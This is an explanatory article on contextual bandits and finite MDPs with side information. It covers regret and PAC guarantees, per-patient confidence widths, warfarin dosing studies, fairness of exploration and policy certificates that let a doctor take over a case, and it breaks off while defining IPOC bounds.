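# Human intervention in decisions made by contextual bandits and finite MDPs with side information

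## How a system learns from one patient or customer after another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. Researchers have proposed it for services that handle people one at a time, such as drug treatment, tutoring, advertising and call centers. The program has some information about each person before it acts, and it keeps learning as it serves them. People who come early, or who differ from everyone before them, may therefore get worse decisions than the rest. Human intervention means that a person makes the decision in such a case instead of the program, but it is hard to know which cases need it. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the program issue, before each case, a bound on how far its performance could fall short of the best possible, so that a doctor could take over the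 treatment or a company could charge the customer less. How much such a bound would add depends on how these programs learn and what guarantees they already have.

### One decision for each patient

A hypothetical clinic treats a chronic illness with one of two drugs, A and B. Each patient arrives with a test result for kidney function. A program reads the result, prescribes a drug, and a month later records how well the patient did on a scale from 0 to 1. Then it takes the next patient.

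The test result is the *context*, or side information, which is whatever the system observes about a person before it acts. The drug is the *action*, and the score a month later is the *reward*. An *episode* is one complete case, here one patient's month of treatment. A *policy* is the rule that determines which action the system takes in each situation.

A learning problem like this, with one action per person, is called a *contextual bandit*. It is difficult because the system observes only the reward for the action it took. If the twelfth patient takes drug A and does poorly, nobody finds out how she would have done on drug B.

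The system can use one patient's results to learn about another only if it assumes some relation between context and reward, and the simplest assumption is that the relation is linear. The context of patient $k$ is a vector $x_k$ whose first entry is always 1 and whose second entry measures kidney impairment from 0 (none) to 1 (severe). Each drug $a$ has an unknown vector $\theta_a$, and the mean reward is the inner product $x_k^\top \theta_a$, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products. Suppose $\theta_A = (0.7, -0.4)$ and $\theta_B = (0.5, 0.1)$. The mean reward for a patient with healthy kidneys is then 0.7 on drug A and 0.5 on drug B, and for a patient with severe impairment it is 0.3 on A and 0.6 on B. The clinic must estimate these four entries from rewards, but every patient who takes drug A provides information about the same $\theta_A$, whatever her test result.

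The *return* is the expected sum of rewards in an episode under a given policy. Here each episode has only one reward. The *optimality gap* is the best achievable return for this context minus the return of the policy in use. A program that gives drug A to the patient with severe impairment has a gap of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 in that episode.

The gap is a difference between expected returns, so the clinic cannot calculate it from one patient's outcome. A patient may recover on the wrong drug or fail to recover on the right one. A large gap is also not the same as a poor prognosis. If a very ill patient's best achievable expected return is 0.3, and the clinic chooses the drug that achieves it, the gap is zero because the other drug would not have raised the expected return.

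### Treatment in several steps

Most treatments involve more than one decision. Suppose the patient comes back every month for $H$ months. At each visit she is in one of three *states* (symptoms controlled, symptoms uncontrolled, side effects), and the program can keep the dose, raise it or switch drugs. The current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each state at the next visit. This is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, and it is finite when it has finitely many states and actions. The policy now has to specify an action for every state at every visit.

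Kidney function still matters, since it influences both how well a dose works and how likely side effects are. In a *finite MDP with side information* the context therefore enters the rewards and the transition probabilities alike. The linear version that Dann and colleagues use in 2019 is

$$r_k(s,a) = (x_k^{(r)})^\top \theta^{(r)}_{s,a}, \qquad P_k(s' \mid s,a) = (x_k^{(p)})^\top \theta^{(p)}_{s',s,a}.$$

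Here $r_k(s,a)$ is the mean reward of action $a$ in state $s$ for patient $k$, and $P_k(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows. The superscripts allow one set of features for rewards and another for transitions. Return and optimality gap keep their meaning:

$$\rho_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_{k,h}\Big), \qquad \Delta_k = \rho_k^\star - \rho_k(\pi_k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy in use and $\rho_k^\star$ is the best return any policy could reach for that patient. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap can be as large as $H$.

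If this model has only one state and one step, it becomes the linear contextual bandit again. The transition probabilities drop out, the index $s$ is unnecessary, and the return of action $a$ is $x_k^\top \theta_a$. If the context is instead always the constant 1, the model becomes an ordinary finite MDP, in which all patients are alike.

The one-step clinic had four unknown numbers. With three states, three actions and the same two features, the clinic has 72 to learn, because each of its 9 reward vectors and 27 transition vectors contains two numbers. Each further blood test adds one number to every vector, or 36 in total.

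The program treats kidney function as context, separate from the patient's state, because it stays fixed throughout an episode. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, explain that adding a fixed feature to the state would split the process into chains with no transitions between them. A program that kept separate statistics for each chain would learn nothing about one kind of patient from another. Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, describe a trade-off between pooling everyone's data, most of which is irrelevant to the present patient, and using only the relevant data, of which there is too little. The linear model is a compromise that pools the data but lets the prediction vary with the context.

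### Trying the less familiar drug

A program that always prescribed whatever had worked best so far could settle on a worse drug early and never switch. If the first few patients on drug B happened to do badly, the program would stop prescribing B and get no more data to correct its estimate of how well B works. It has to *explore*, which means taking some actions partly to learn from their results.

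A common way to explore is *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. For each action, the program computes an estimate of the reward and a *confidence width*, a margin on either side of the estimate that contains the true value with high probability. It then takes the action with the highest upper limit. Suppose that, for patients of one kind, drug A has an estimated reward of 0.60 after 100 patients and drug B has 0.50 after 4, and that the width is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ patients. The upper limits are 0.65 for A and 0.75 for B, so the next patient gets B. If B is the better drug, the program has found it. If the estimate for B stays at 0.50, its upper limit drops below 0.65 after eight more patients and the program returns to A.

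Those eight patients each received a drug that was worse by 0.10 on average, for the benefit of later patients. Exploration always means worse results for some patients, and in treatments with several steps the decline can be abrupt. Dann and colleagues note in their 2019 paper that performance often drops sharply when a program begins to explore a new part of the state space.

In an MDP, the same principle applies to whole courses of treatment. *Online learning in MDPs with side information* (Abbasi-Yadkori and Neu, 2018) traces the principle to Lai and Robbins (1985) and presents an algorithm that keeps a set of models that fit the data so far. When a patient arrives, the algorithm picks the model from this set and the policy that together give the highest predicted return for her context. It does this efficiently by working backward from the last step to the first.

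Optimism works because the predicted return is at least as high as the best achievable return, as long as the true model is in the set. The optimality gap is therefore at most the difference between the return the program predicted and the return its policy actually achieves. So the program loses a lot only where it greatly overestimates its policy, and it has the most to learn from those cases. More data shrink the set of models and reduce the overestimate.

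### Guarantees that cover many patients at once

Theorists judge such algorithms mainly by two measures. *Regret* is the sum of the optimality gaps over the first $T$ episodes,

$$R(T) = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \Delta_k .$$

A regret bound is an upper limit on this sum. It typically grows like $\sqrt{T}$, so the average gap per patient tends to zero. A *PAC bound* (for "probably approximately correct") sets a finite limit on the number of episodes whose gap exceeds a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, and this limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

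Consider three clinics with eight patients each, and suppose an all-knowing observer could write down the gaps.

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Regret | Gaps above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clinic | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Second clinic | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Third clinic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |

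All three clinics satisfy a regret bound of 0.5 and a PAC bound that allows one gap above 0.1. But in the first clinic every patient had slightly inferior care, while in each of the others one patient had much worse care than she could have had. Nobody can tell from the two bounds which clinic is which, or whether to worry about the third patient or the seventh.

A patient's outcome does not show whether the system chose the best drug. If it chose a drug with a 30% chance of recovery when the best drug offered 70%, three in ten such patients would still recover, while three in ten given the best drug would not. The outcome also arrives only after treatment ends, too late for a doctor to intervene.

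Even over long runs, a regret bound does not rule out the worst treatment for some patients. With regret of at most $\sqrt{T}$ and one decision per patient, 10,000 patients may have a total gap of 100. That is an average of 0.01, but 100 of those patients could each have the largest possible gap of 1. After a million patients, the average falls to 0.001, but the number who could have the largest gap rises to 1,000. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) uses drug treatment to show that a regret bound does not distinguish a few severe complications from many minor side effects, and that even an optimal bound allows infinitely many patients to receive the worst available treatment. PAC bounds have a different weakness, because an algorithm can satisfy one while remaining suboptimal by $\varepsilon/2$ in every episode. Many algorithms designed for PAC bounds behave this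 way because they stop learning once they find a policy within the tolerance.

The two measures also conflict. The 2017 paper proves that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small $\varepsilon$ and an expected regret that grows more slowly than $T$, for all problems with two actions. A finite PAC bound requires the program to give up on an apparently inferior drug after finitely many trials. In another clinic, where that drug is actually better, the program may also give up on it and then do slightly worse on every later patient. The paper avoids this conflict by requiring regret to be small with high probability instead of on average. Its stronger criterion, Uniform-PAC, limits the number of gaps above $\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon$ at once, and it implies both a PAC bound and a high-probability regret bound. An algorithm that meets it also converges to optimal policies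 with high probability. This is an improvement, but it only limits how many mistakes occur and does not help find them.

### From the first regret bound to 2026

Abbasi-Yadkori and Neu introduced the setting of patients with known test results, in which each episode corresponds to a patient or customer. They used a generalized linear model, in which a fixed curve such as the sigmoid turns the inner product into a number between 0 and 1. The inner product alone could be negative or greater than 1, so it could not serve as a probability. Their regret bound, the first for this setting, grows like $\sqrt{T}$ and holds for any sequence of contexts, so the patients need not resemble a random sample.

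A year later Hallak and colleagues gave the problem its usual name, the contextual MDP, but they studied a harder version in which the context is hidden. Their example is a website that does not know a visitor's age or gender and has to infer her customer type from the pages she opens. With every new visitor, the system makes worse choices than it could until it has identified her type, so the regret grows in proportion to the number of visitors. Modi and colleagues objected that a single patient's treatment may be too short for the system to infer the context, and returned to contexts that the system observes at the start.

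If similar patients are assumed only to respond similarly, the program can divide the space of contexts into small regions and treat the patients in each region as alike, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of tests. With ten intervals for each test, two tests give 100 regions and ten tests give ten billion. Modi and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this growth under the similarity assumption alone. They then assumed that each patient is a mixture, in known proportions, of $d$ basic types whose responses are unknown. A patient might be 70% one type and 30% another. Under this linear assumption, the number of poorly handled episodes grows only polynomially with $d$. Their estimation routine either returns an accurate prediction or signals that it cannot make one, but the program uses this signal to guide exploration, not to call a person.

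Since then most theorists have tried to do without linearity. They let the relation between context and outcome be any member of a large class of functions and leave the fitting to a standard regression routine, which they call an *oracle*. *Optimism in Face of a Context* (Levy and Mansour, 2022) extended optimism to this setting, on the condition that every policy reaches every state with some minimum probability. *Offline Oracle-Efficient Learning for Contextual MDPs via Layerwise Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Qian, Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2024) removed that condition and kept regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, with a number of oracle calls that grows only logarithmically in $T$. However, doubling the number of states quadruples its regret bound. *Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs* (Levy, Rosenberg and colleagues, February 2026) reduced that factor to about 1.4 with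 a simpler algorithm, and its bound matches the known lower bound in everything except the number of steps per episode.

Regret bounds have also improved for special cases. *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows that when the context determines only which actions are available, as when a shop has run out of an item, learning is essentially as easy as with no context. For one-step problems with arbitrarily changing losses, *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (November 2026) achieved the $\sqrt{T}$ rate, while earlier algorithms using the same kind of oracle had reached only $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, this reduces regret over a million rounds from 10,000 to 1,000.

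The theory is strong when measured by regret, but some of this progress has made it less useful to a doctor deciding about an individual patient. The results of Levy, Qian and their coauthors assume that contexts are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) notes the same restriction for bandit algorithms that use offline regression. Abbasi-Yadkori and Neu did not need this assumption. The confidence bounds have also changed. In the linear models, each context has its own confidence width, whereas Levy and Mansour's bound holds only on average over contexts, a property they call "optimism in expectation". Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity Characterization for Linear Contextual MDPs*, likewise define success as a small gap averaged over contexts and time. If one patient in a thousand has an unusual combination of test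 results, the program can treat every such patient as badly as possible, with a gap of 1, and add only 0.001 to that average.

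## Warfarin dosing and patients with rare backgrounds

Dann and colleagues expect a learning program to find a good policy quickly for common contexts, while its performance for unusual patients may be "significantly more variable" because it has little data on them. In a linear model, the program can calculate this difference before it treats anyone, because the confidence width depends on how much data it has from similar patients.

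### The confidence width for one patient

Take a single treatment, and let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the contexts of the patients who have received it and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ their rewards. The program estimates the treatment's unknown vector $\theta$ by regularized least squares:

$$N = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top, \qquad \hat\theta = N^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i r_i .$$

The data matrix $N$ measures how much data the program has in each direction of the context space. The regularizer $\lambda$ is a positive number that keeps $N$ invertible and pulls the estimate toward zero when data are scarce.

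When a new patient arrives with context $x$, the error in her predicted reward is $x^\top(\hat\theta - \theta)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates this error into two factors:

$$|x^\top(\hat\theta-\theta)| \;\le\; \|x\|_{N^{-1}}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_{N}, \qquad \|x\|_{N^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top N^{-1}x}.$$

The second factor is the error in the whole vector, and it is the same whoever the patient is. Dann and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it stays below

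$$c = \sqrt{\lambda d} + \sqrt{\tfrac12 \ln\frac{S(SA+A+H)}{\delta} + \tfrac14 \ln\frac{\det N}{\det \lambda I}}\,,$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. The first term allows for the pull toward zero, on the assumption that $\theta$ is no longer than $\sqrt d$. The second term allows for chance in the patients' outcomes. It contains $S$, $A$ and $H$ because the bounds for all states, actions and steps have to hold together, and it contains the determinant because they have to hold after every episode.

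The confidence width for this patient is therefore $c\,\|x\|_{N^{-1}}$, a multiplier times the norm of her context under the inverse data matrix. Only the norm depends on her, and it is smaller when earlier patients provided more data in the direction of her context.

The norm is easiest to interpret when contexts are *one-hot*, meaning each patient belongs to exactly one group and has a 1 in that group's entry and 0 everywhere else. The data matrix is then diagonal, and the norm for a patient from a group with $n_g$ earlier members is $1/\sqrt{n_g+\lambda}$. A group with a hundredth as many earlier members as another therefore has a width about ten times as large.

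### Nine hundred common patients and nine rare ones

Suppose a clinic has two treatments and two groups of patients, one common and one rare. The regularizer is 1, the failure probability is 0.05, and each treatment has gone to 900 common patients and 9 rare ones. With one state, two actions and one step, $S(SA+A+H)$ equals 5. The data matrix for each treatment has 901 and 10 on its diagonal, so

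$$c = \sqrt2 + \sqrt{\tfrac12\ln 100 + \tfrac14 \ln 9010} \approx 1.41 + 2.14 = 3.55 .$$

| | Common patient | Rare patient |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients on each treatment | 900 | 9 |
| Norm of the context | 0.033 | 0.316 |
| Confidence width | 0.12 | 1.12 |
| Full interval | about 0.24 wide | all of 0 to 1 |

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the interval for the rare patient gives the clinic no more information than it had before it treated anyone.

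The formula is conservative, but even an ordinary 95% interval would be wide for the rare patient. For a recovery rate near one half, that interval is about ±0.03 with 900 patients and ±0.33 with nine, which covers two thirds of the possible range.

If the mix of patients stays at 100 to 1, narrowing the full interval for a rare patient to 0.25 would take 29 years at 20 new patients a day. The width on each side has to fall to 0.125, which requires about 1,050 rare patients on each treatment, or some 210,000 patients in all. The interval for a common patient would be narrower than anyone needed long before then.

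An optimistic learner would not split patients evenly between the treatments, an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose the treatments help 70% and 50% of common patients, and the learner's estimates match these rates. It would give the worse treatment to only about 140 of the 1,800 common patients, because after that the worse treatment's upper limit would be below the better one's. For rare patients, the two upper limits are equal. Dann and colleagues cap upper limits at the largest possible return, here 1, and with a width of 1.12 both treatments are at the cap. The treatment a rare patient gets therefore depends on how the program breaks ties.

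### Poor estimates and deliberate exploration

A program can give a patient the worse treatment because its estimates are wrong. Suppose treatment A helps 70% of rare patients and treatment B helps 50%. After nine patients on each, B has had more successes than A about 13% of the time, and the two tie another 13% of the time. After 900 patients on each, B is practically never ahead.

Exploration can lead to the worse treatment even when the estimates are right, including for common patients. Dann and colleagues ran a learner on a problem with 100 actions and no context, so every episode was equally familiar. Its performance still dropped occasionally, when it retried an inferior action to confirm that it was inferior. A warning system that checked only how familiar each case was would have missed all of these drops.

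In the linear model, exploration can resume after it seems to have ended. The multiplier $c$ grows with the determinant of the data matrix, which includes all patients on a treatment, while the norm for a rare patient shrinks only if the program treats more patients like her. If a thousand times as many common patients received a treatment and no more rare ones did, the width for a rare patient would rise from 1.12 to 1.24. Dann and colleagues use this effect to construct a problem with two alternating contexts, each with a different best action. No matter how long the program has run, the upper limit for the neglected action eventually rises above the other action's limit, and the program tries the worse action again.

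The two causes need different remedies. If the program is exploring, someone can tell it to use the treatment with the best estimate for this patient. If the estimates are poor, that instruction does not help, and a better decision requires information the program does not have.

### Rare combinations of common features

A patient can be rare because she combines characteristics that are each common. Suppose the context consists of a constant, an indicator for old age and an indicator for kidney disease. 3,000 young patients with healthy kidneys, 3,000 old patients with healthy kidneys and 3,000 young patients with kidney disease have received a treatment, but no old patient with kidney disease has.

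The program has no data on old patients with kidney disease, but the linear model can still predict the outcome for such a patient by adding the separate effects of age and kidney disease. With the same regularizer and failure probability as before, the norm of her context is about 0.032, the multiplier is 4.6 and the width is 0.15. This interval is narrower than the one for the rare group, even though the program had data on nine patients from that group. If the model is correct, this confidence is justified, and it is the main advantage of pooling data across patients.

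If the model is wrong, its confidence intervals can miss the true value. Suppose the treatment helps 70% of young patients with healthy kidneys, 60% of old patients and 50% of those with kidney disease. The model predicts 40% for someone with both conditions, with an interval from 25% to 55%. If the two conditions make each other worse and the true figure is 10%, the interval excludes it, and the earlier data could not have revealed the mistake because no patient had both. The clinic could add a fourth feature that equals 1 only for patients with both conditions. Their interval would then run from 0 to 1, which is accurate but useless until such patients arrive. The clinic's choice of features therefore determines which patients count as rare.

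### What a bandit learned from 5,528 warfarin patients

Warfarin, a widely used drug against blood clots, is a natural test for these methods because the right dose varies up to tenfold between people. Doctors usually start everyone on 5 mg a day and adjust the dose over a few weeks as they monitor clotting. A first dose that is too low can lead to a stroke, and one that is too high can lead to internal bleeding. Nearly 43,000 emergency department visits a year in the United States involve harm from inappropriate dosing.

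Bastani and Bayati, in *Online Decision-Making with High-Dimensional Covariates*, tested several bandit algorithms on the records of patients from nine countries, which include the dose that doctors eventually found to be right for 5,528 of them. Each patient has 93 features, including age, weight, race, other illnesses and medicines, and variants of two genes that affect the response to warfarin. The algorithms chose among a low first dose (under 3 mg a day, right for 33% of patients), a medium one (3 to 7 mg, right for 54%) and a high one (over 7 mg, right for 13%). The reward was 0 for the right dose and −1 for a wrong one. Bastani and Bayati ran each algorithm on ten random orderings of the patients and compared it with the doctors' usual rule of giving everyone the medium dose.

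Their own algorithm, the LASSO Bandit, uses a form of regression that ignores most features at first and includes more of them as data accumulate. It also tries each dose at scheduled times. The doctors' rule made the fewest errors for the first 200 patients, and after that the LASSO Bandit was ahead. A similar algorithm that used ordinary least squares needed more than 1,500 patients to make fewer errors than the doctors' rule. Two optimistic algorithms were still making more errors than the doctors' rule when the data ended.

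A rough calculation with the width formula suggests why the optimistic algorithms did so badly. If the three doses were equally common, each would have about 1,840 patients. With 93 features, none of them redundant, the norm for a typical patient would be about $\sqrt{93/1840} \approx 0.22$. The first term of the multiplier alone is $\sqrt{93} \approx 9.6$ when the regularizer is 1, so the width would be more than 2. The interval would then cover all of 0 to 1 for both typical and rare patients, and the program would still be exploring on all of them. The algorithms tested used somewhat different formulas, but they had the same difficulty with many features and few patients.

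The overall success of the LASSO Bandit conceals large differences between patients. Bastani and Bayati report its choices after 5,000 patients according to the dose that each patient turned out to need:

| Right dose | Share of patients | Given low | Given medium | Given high | Correct under doctors' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33% | 57% | 42% | 1% | 0% |
| Medium | 54% | 14% | 83% | 3% | 100% |
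| High | 13% | 3% | 90% | 7% | 0% |

Overall, the algorithm gave the right dose to about 65% of patients, compared with 54% under the doctors' rule. Patients who needed a low dose gained most. For about 9% of all patients, the algorithm gave a wrong dose where the doctors' rule would have given the right one. Clinicians had worried that the algorithm might give a low dose to someone who needed a high one, or the reverse. This happened to 0.7% of patients, and it never happens under the doctors' rule.

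The smallest group, patients who needed a high dose, did worst by far, with 93% on the wrong dose. Rarity need not be the cause, because the dose a patient needs is an outcome that is not part of the context the program has when it chooses. Suppose that, among patients with the same features, 60% need a medium dose and 30% a high one. Even a program with perfect estimates would give all of them the medium dose, because that minimizes the number of errors. Its optimality gap would be zero, so a warning based on the gap would not protect the patients who need a high dose. They need a more informative test, or a reward that counts some errors as worse than others, as Bastani and Bayati suggest.

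### Testing on patients who have already been treated

The warfarin records make such tests possible because they contain the right dose for every patient. The researcher can check any dose an algorithm chooses against the record, then give the algorithm only the result for that dose. Most medical records contain only the result of the treatment the patient received.

Bastani and Bayati acknowledge that warfarin dosing is not truly a bandit problem, because doctors find the right dose in the end even if they start with the wrong one. They consider the choice between chemotherapy drugs a better application, because a patient may receive only one treatment. In their test, the program's exploration harmed no one, and feedback was immediate, whereas a clinic would wait weeks for it. The reward measured agreement with the final dose, not strokes or bleeding.

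The comparison with doctors depends heavily on where researchers set the boundaries between dose groups. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm for High-Dimensional Contextual Linear Bandit* (2021) objects that the three groups are very unequal and divides the same 5,528 patients into four nearly equal ones. The doctors' fixed dose is then right for only 27.9% of patients, so regrouping alone raises its error rate from 46% to 72%. In *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*, Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li (2026) used a cleaned version of the data with 5,650 patients and 31 features, in which the best single dose is wrong for 38.2% of patients. So when an algorithm is said to "beat doctors" at warfarin dosing, it beats a fixed starting dose under one particular grouping, before the doctors have made any adjustment.

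Recent studies have used the records in ways that reveal even less about unusual patients. *Managing Self-Learning Experts under Per-Round Budget Constraints* (2025) tests an algorithm that can update only a few of its prediction models in each round. The test has more rounds than there are patients, so it draws repeatedly from the same records. Suppose nine of the 5,528 patients carry a certain gene variant. In 100,000 draws, a carrier would appear about 160 times, and the algorithm's confidence width would shrink accordingly, even though the data came from only nine people. Bastani and Bayati noted that repeated draws can make confidence intervals too narrow, and avoided this problem in their main results by reordering the patients instead.

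*Catching a Moving Subspace* (2026) uses the warfarin patients to calibrate a simulation. It assumes that only a few combinations of the 93 features matter and that these combinations change over time. With three combinations, its algorithm had 67.3% less regret over 5,000 rounds than LinUCB, the standard optimistic algorithm for linear contextual bandits. In a similar simulation for the antibiotic vancomycin, the reduction was between 14.5% and 36.4%, depending on the number of combinations. The assumption leaves the algorithm with much less to learn, which should help patients with unusual features as long as it holds for them too, but we can't tell from total regret whether they benefited.

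Another approach learns from existing records without any exploration. *Optimizing Warfarin Dosing Using Contextual Bandit* (Huang, Downs and Rahmani, 2024) uses only doses that earlier policies had chosen, and estimates from the same kind of data how well a new policy would do. The resulting policies did better than the baselines, even without genetic information and even when the earlier policy was poor. This approach avoids experiments on patients, but if hardly anyone with a rare background received a high dose, the records contain little evidence about how such people respond to it.

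### Who bears the cost of exploration

The warfarin results concern errors, but exploration can also burden some groups more than others. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows that the presence of a majority can make a minority worse off, even when a single policy would be best for everyone.

Their example is a program that recommends driving routes over two bridges. The majority, 95% of users, can reach only the top bridge. Most of the minority, the other 5%, can reach only the bottom bridge, but one in twenty of them can reach either. These users, one in 400 overall, are the only ones with a choice of bridge.

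With everyone in the system, the program gets plenty of data about the top bridge and relatively little about the bottom one. An optimistic program therefore sends users who can take either bridge over the bottom one, to learn more about it. If the top bridge is faster, these users lose time, whereas a program serving only the minority would have had plenty of data about the bottom bridge and sent them over the top one. If the bottom bridge is faster, the majority's presence helps the minority instead.

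Raghavan and colleagues prove that the minority's regret under LinUCB stays constant in the favorable case and grows like $\sqrt T$ in the unfavorable one, where $T$ is the number of users. No algorithm can always match the better of the two. The bridges differ so little that data from $T$ users cannot reliably show which is faster, and any algorithm must therefore be wrong often in one case or the other.

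The harm in this example is tiny in absolute terms. The bridges differ by $1/\sqrt T$, which is 0.001 for a million users. About 2,500 of those users have a choice, so together they lose at most 2.5, where one trip can be worth up to 1. The example proves that more data can hurt a minority, but not that the harm is large in practice. Something similar could happen in a clinic where allergies rule out one of two drugs for most patients, so that only the few who can take either are subject to exploration.

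The harm nearly disappears if the data are diverse enough. Raghavan and colleagues assume that every feature of every context varies by a small random amount. A *greedy* program, which always takes the action with the best estimate and never explores on purpose, then learns enough from this variation. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret for the minority matches that of any algorithm, whether that algorithm serves everyone or only the minority. The assumption suits measurements such as weight or blood pressure, but not a gene variant that a patient either has or lacks, so the result gives little assurance for the rare group in the one-hot example.

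In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek (2021) found a more general conflict between efficiency and fairness. When several groups can supply the same information, a policy that minimizes total regret collects it wherever doing so adds the least regret, which can place the burden on the groups that are already worst off. Baek proposes dividing the burden by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the groups' gains and so gives weight to a group that would otherwise gain little. The fairer policies increase total regret only slightly. A case study applies them to warfarin dosing across races and age groups. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) instead minimizes the regret of the worst-off group. How much the groups gain by exploring together depends on which actions they have in common.

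Exploration can benefit the person concerned. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) considers lending, where a bank learns whether someone would repay only if it grants the loan. Members of a group that rarely received loans in the past look risky partly because the bank has little data about them, and its refusals keep the data scarce. The paper sketches extra exploration for groups with greater uncertainty, which in this case means giving loans to more of their members. For a patient, however, exploration may mean receiving a drug that turns out to be worse. Whether a rare group should get more or less exploration therefore depends on how the uncertain action affects the person who receives it.

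### Recruiting rare patients on purpose

The organizers of a clinical trial can look for people with a particular disease or genetic marker instead of waiting for rare patients to arrive. Brunskill and colleagues calculate how many patients of each kind to recruit so that the resulting policy has a small average gap across the population. They assume that the organizers know how common each context is in that population.

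Their bound on this average gap depends on the squared norm from the confidence width, taken for the least certain action and averaged over the population. If a trial recruits its $T$ participants at random, the expected value of this quantity is at least about $d/T$, however the trial assigns treatments. This limit does not apply if the trial also chooses its participants.

Brunskill and colleagues illustrate the advantage with one common type of patient and several rare ones. In the version with ten types, each of the nine rare types makes up 1% of the population. Every treatment is equally good for the common type, and each rare type has one treatment that works. A random sample of 1,000 participants contains about ten patients of each rare type. The design that minimizes the uncertainty recruits about 54 of each, because it recruits every type in proportion to the square root of its share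 of the population. The rare types then make up almost half of the trial instead of 9%, and the uncertainty measure, before dividing by the number of participants, falls from 10 to about 3.4. The advantage grows in larger versions, and the bound on the gap improves by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$.

The clinic with two treatments would benefit even more. If it could recruit equal numbers from both groups, it would need about 930 patients from each group on each treatment to get an interval of 0.25, or 3,700 in all instead of 210,000. But if about one person in 100 is rare and only a test can identify them, the clinic would still have to test about 190,000 people to find enough rare patients. Recruiting this way helps most when a registry or an existing diagnosis already identifies them.

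On the warfarin records, the method often needed 5,000 fewer samples than its competitors to reach a similar error rate. It also worked well when it estimated how common each context was from a quarter of the patients, without knowing their outcomes. The method plans all recruitment before the first result comes in, so a trial can treat its participants at the same time. In this test, a sample is one patient paired with one dose, and the program could draw the same patient again with another dose. The records allow this because they contain the right answer for every dose, but a live trial can give each patient only one first dose. Brunskill and colleagues also expect the true relation between features and rewards to be nonlinear, so good results on warfarin do not guarantee valid intervals for unusual combinations of features.

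Because the method aims at a small average gap, it still gives each rare type little weight. An organizer who wants reliable treatment for every type would have to limit the uncertainty for each one and recruit accordingly. A clinic that must treat whoever comes in cannot choose its patients, so it may have to leave decisions about a rare group to a doctor until it has enough data on that group.

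## A bound on performance issued before each case

A clinic that treats whoever comes in has to decide for each new patient whether to let the program choose the treatment. The confidence widths could inform this decision, but a treatment with several states and steps involves dozens of them, too many for a doctor to combine in her head. Dann and colleagues proposed that the program combine them into a *policy certificate*, a bound on the performance of the policy it is about to use. The program issues the certificate after observing the context and before taking any action, when a doctor can still take over.

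### How good the policy is, and how much better another could be

A *return certificate* is an interval that contains, with high probability, the policy's return, which is how well patients like this one do on average under the program's policy. An *optimality certificate* is a high-probability upper bound on the optimality gap, which is how much better these patients could do under some other policy.

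Even a precise estimate of a policy's return can leave large uncertainty about the gap between that return and the best achievable one. Suppose a clinic has given drug A to 10,000 similar patients and has never tried drug B. It can certify a recovery rate between 0.49 and 0.51 on drug A, but drug B might cure everyone, so the gap could be as large as 0.51. An optimality certificate therefore also requires an upper bound on the best achievable return.

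The Stanford AI Lab, in a plain-language account of the work, describes one interval that serves both purposes because it contains the policy's return and the best achievable return. The lower end of the interval is the least the policy should achieve, and the length is the most it could fall short. Three patients with one decision each might get these intervals:

| Interval | Return at least | Gap at most | What the doctor learns |
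|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Good prospects, and little to gain from another policy |
| 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | Poor prospects, and little to gain from another policy |
| 0.20 to 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | The program has too little data to rule out a large loss |

A doctor may still want to see the patient with the interval from 0.20 to 0.25. The gap compares the program's policy only with policies that use the program's own actions and context, whereas a doctor might suggest surgery or notice something that no test recorded. The patient with the interval from 0.20 to 0.90 may already be getting the best possible treatment, so a large certificate is a reason to look at her case but not evidence that the program has chosen badly.

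Both certificates concern expected returns, so neither predicts one patient's outcome. If the reward is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, 10 to 15 of every 100 patients with the interval from 0.85 to 0.90 will not recover, even if the policy is optimal. A drug that leaves every patient half well has the same expected return as one that cures half of them and does nothing for the rest, so a certificate cannot be used to tell them apart. Dann and colleagues did not give guarantees about the reward actually received in an episode, which they left to future work.

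### Certificates have to be valid and have to shrink

A program can issue valid certificates without learning anything. If it certifies the largest possible gap, $H$, for everyone, it is always right. Dann and colleagues therefore require more than validity. In their definition, an algorithm has an *IPOC bound* (for "individual policy certificates") if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its certificates $\varepsilon_k$ satisfy

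$$\varepsilon_k \ge \Delta_k \quad \text{for every episode } k$$

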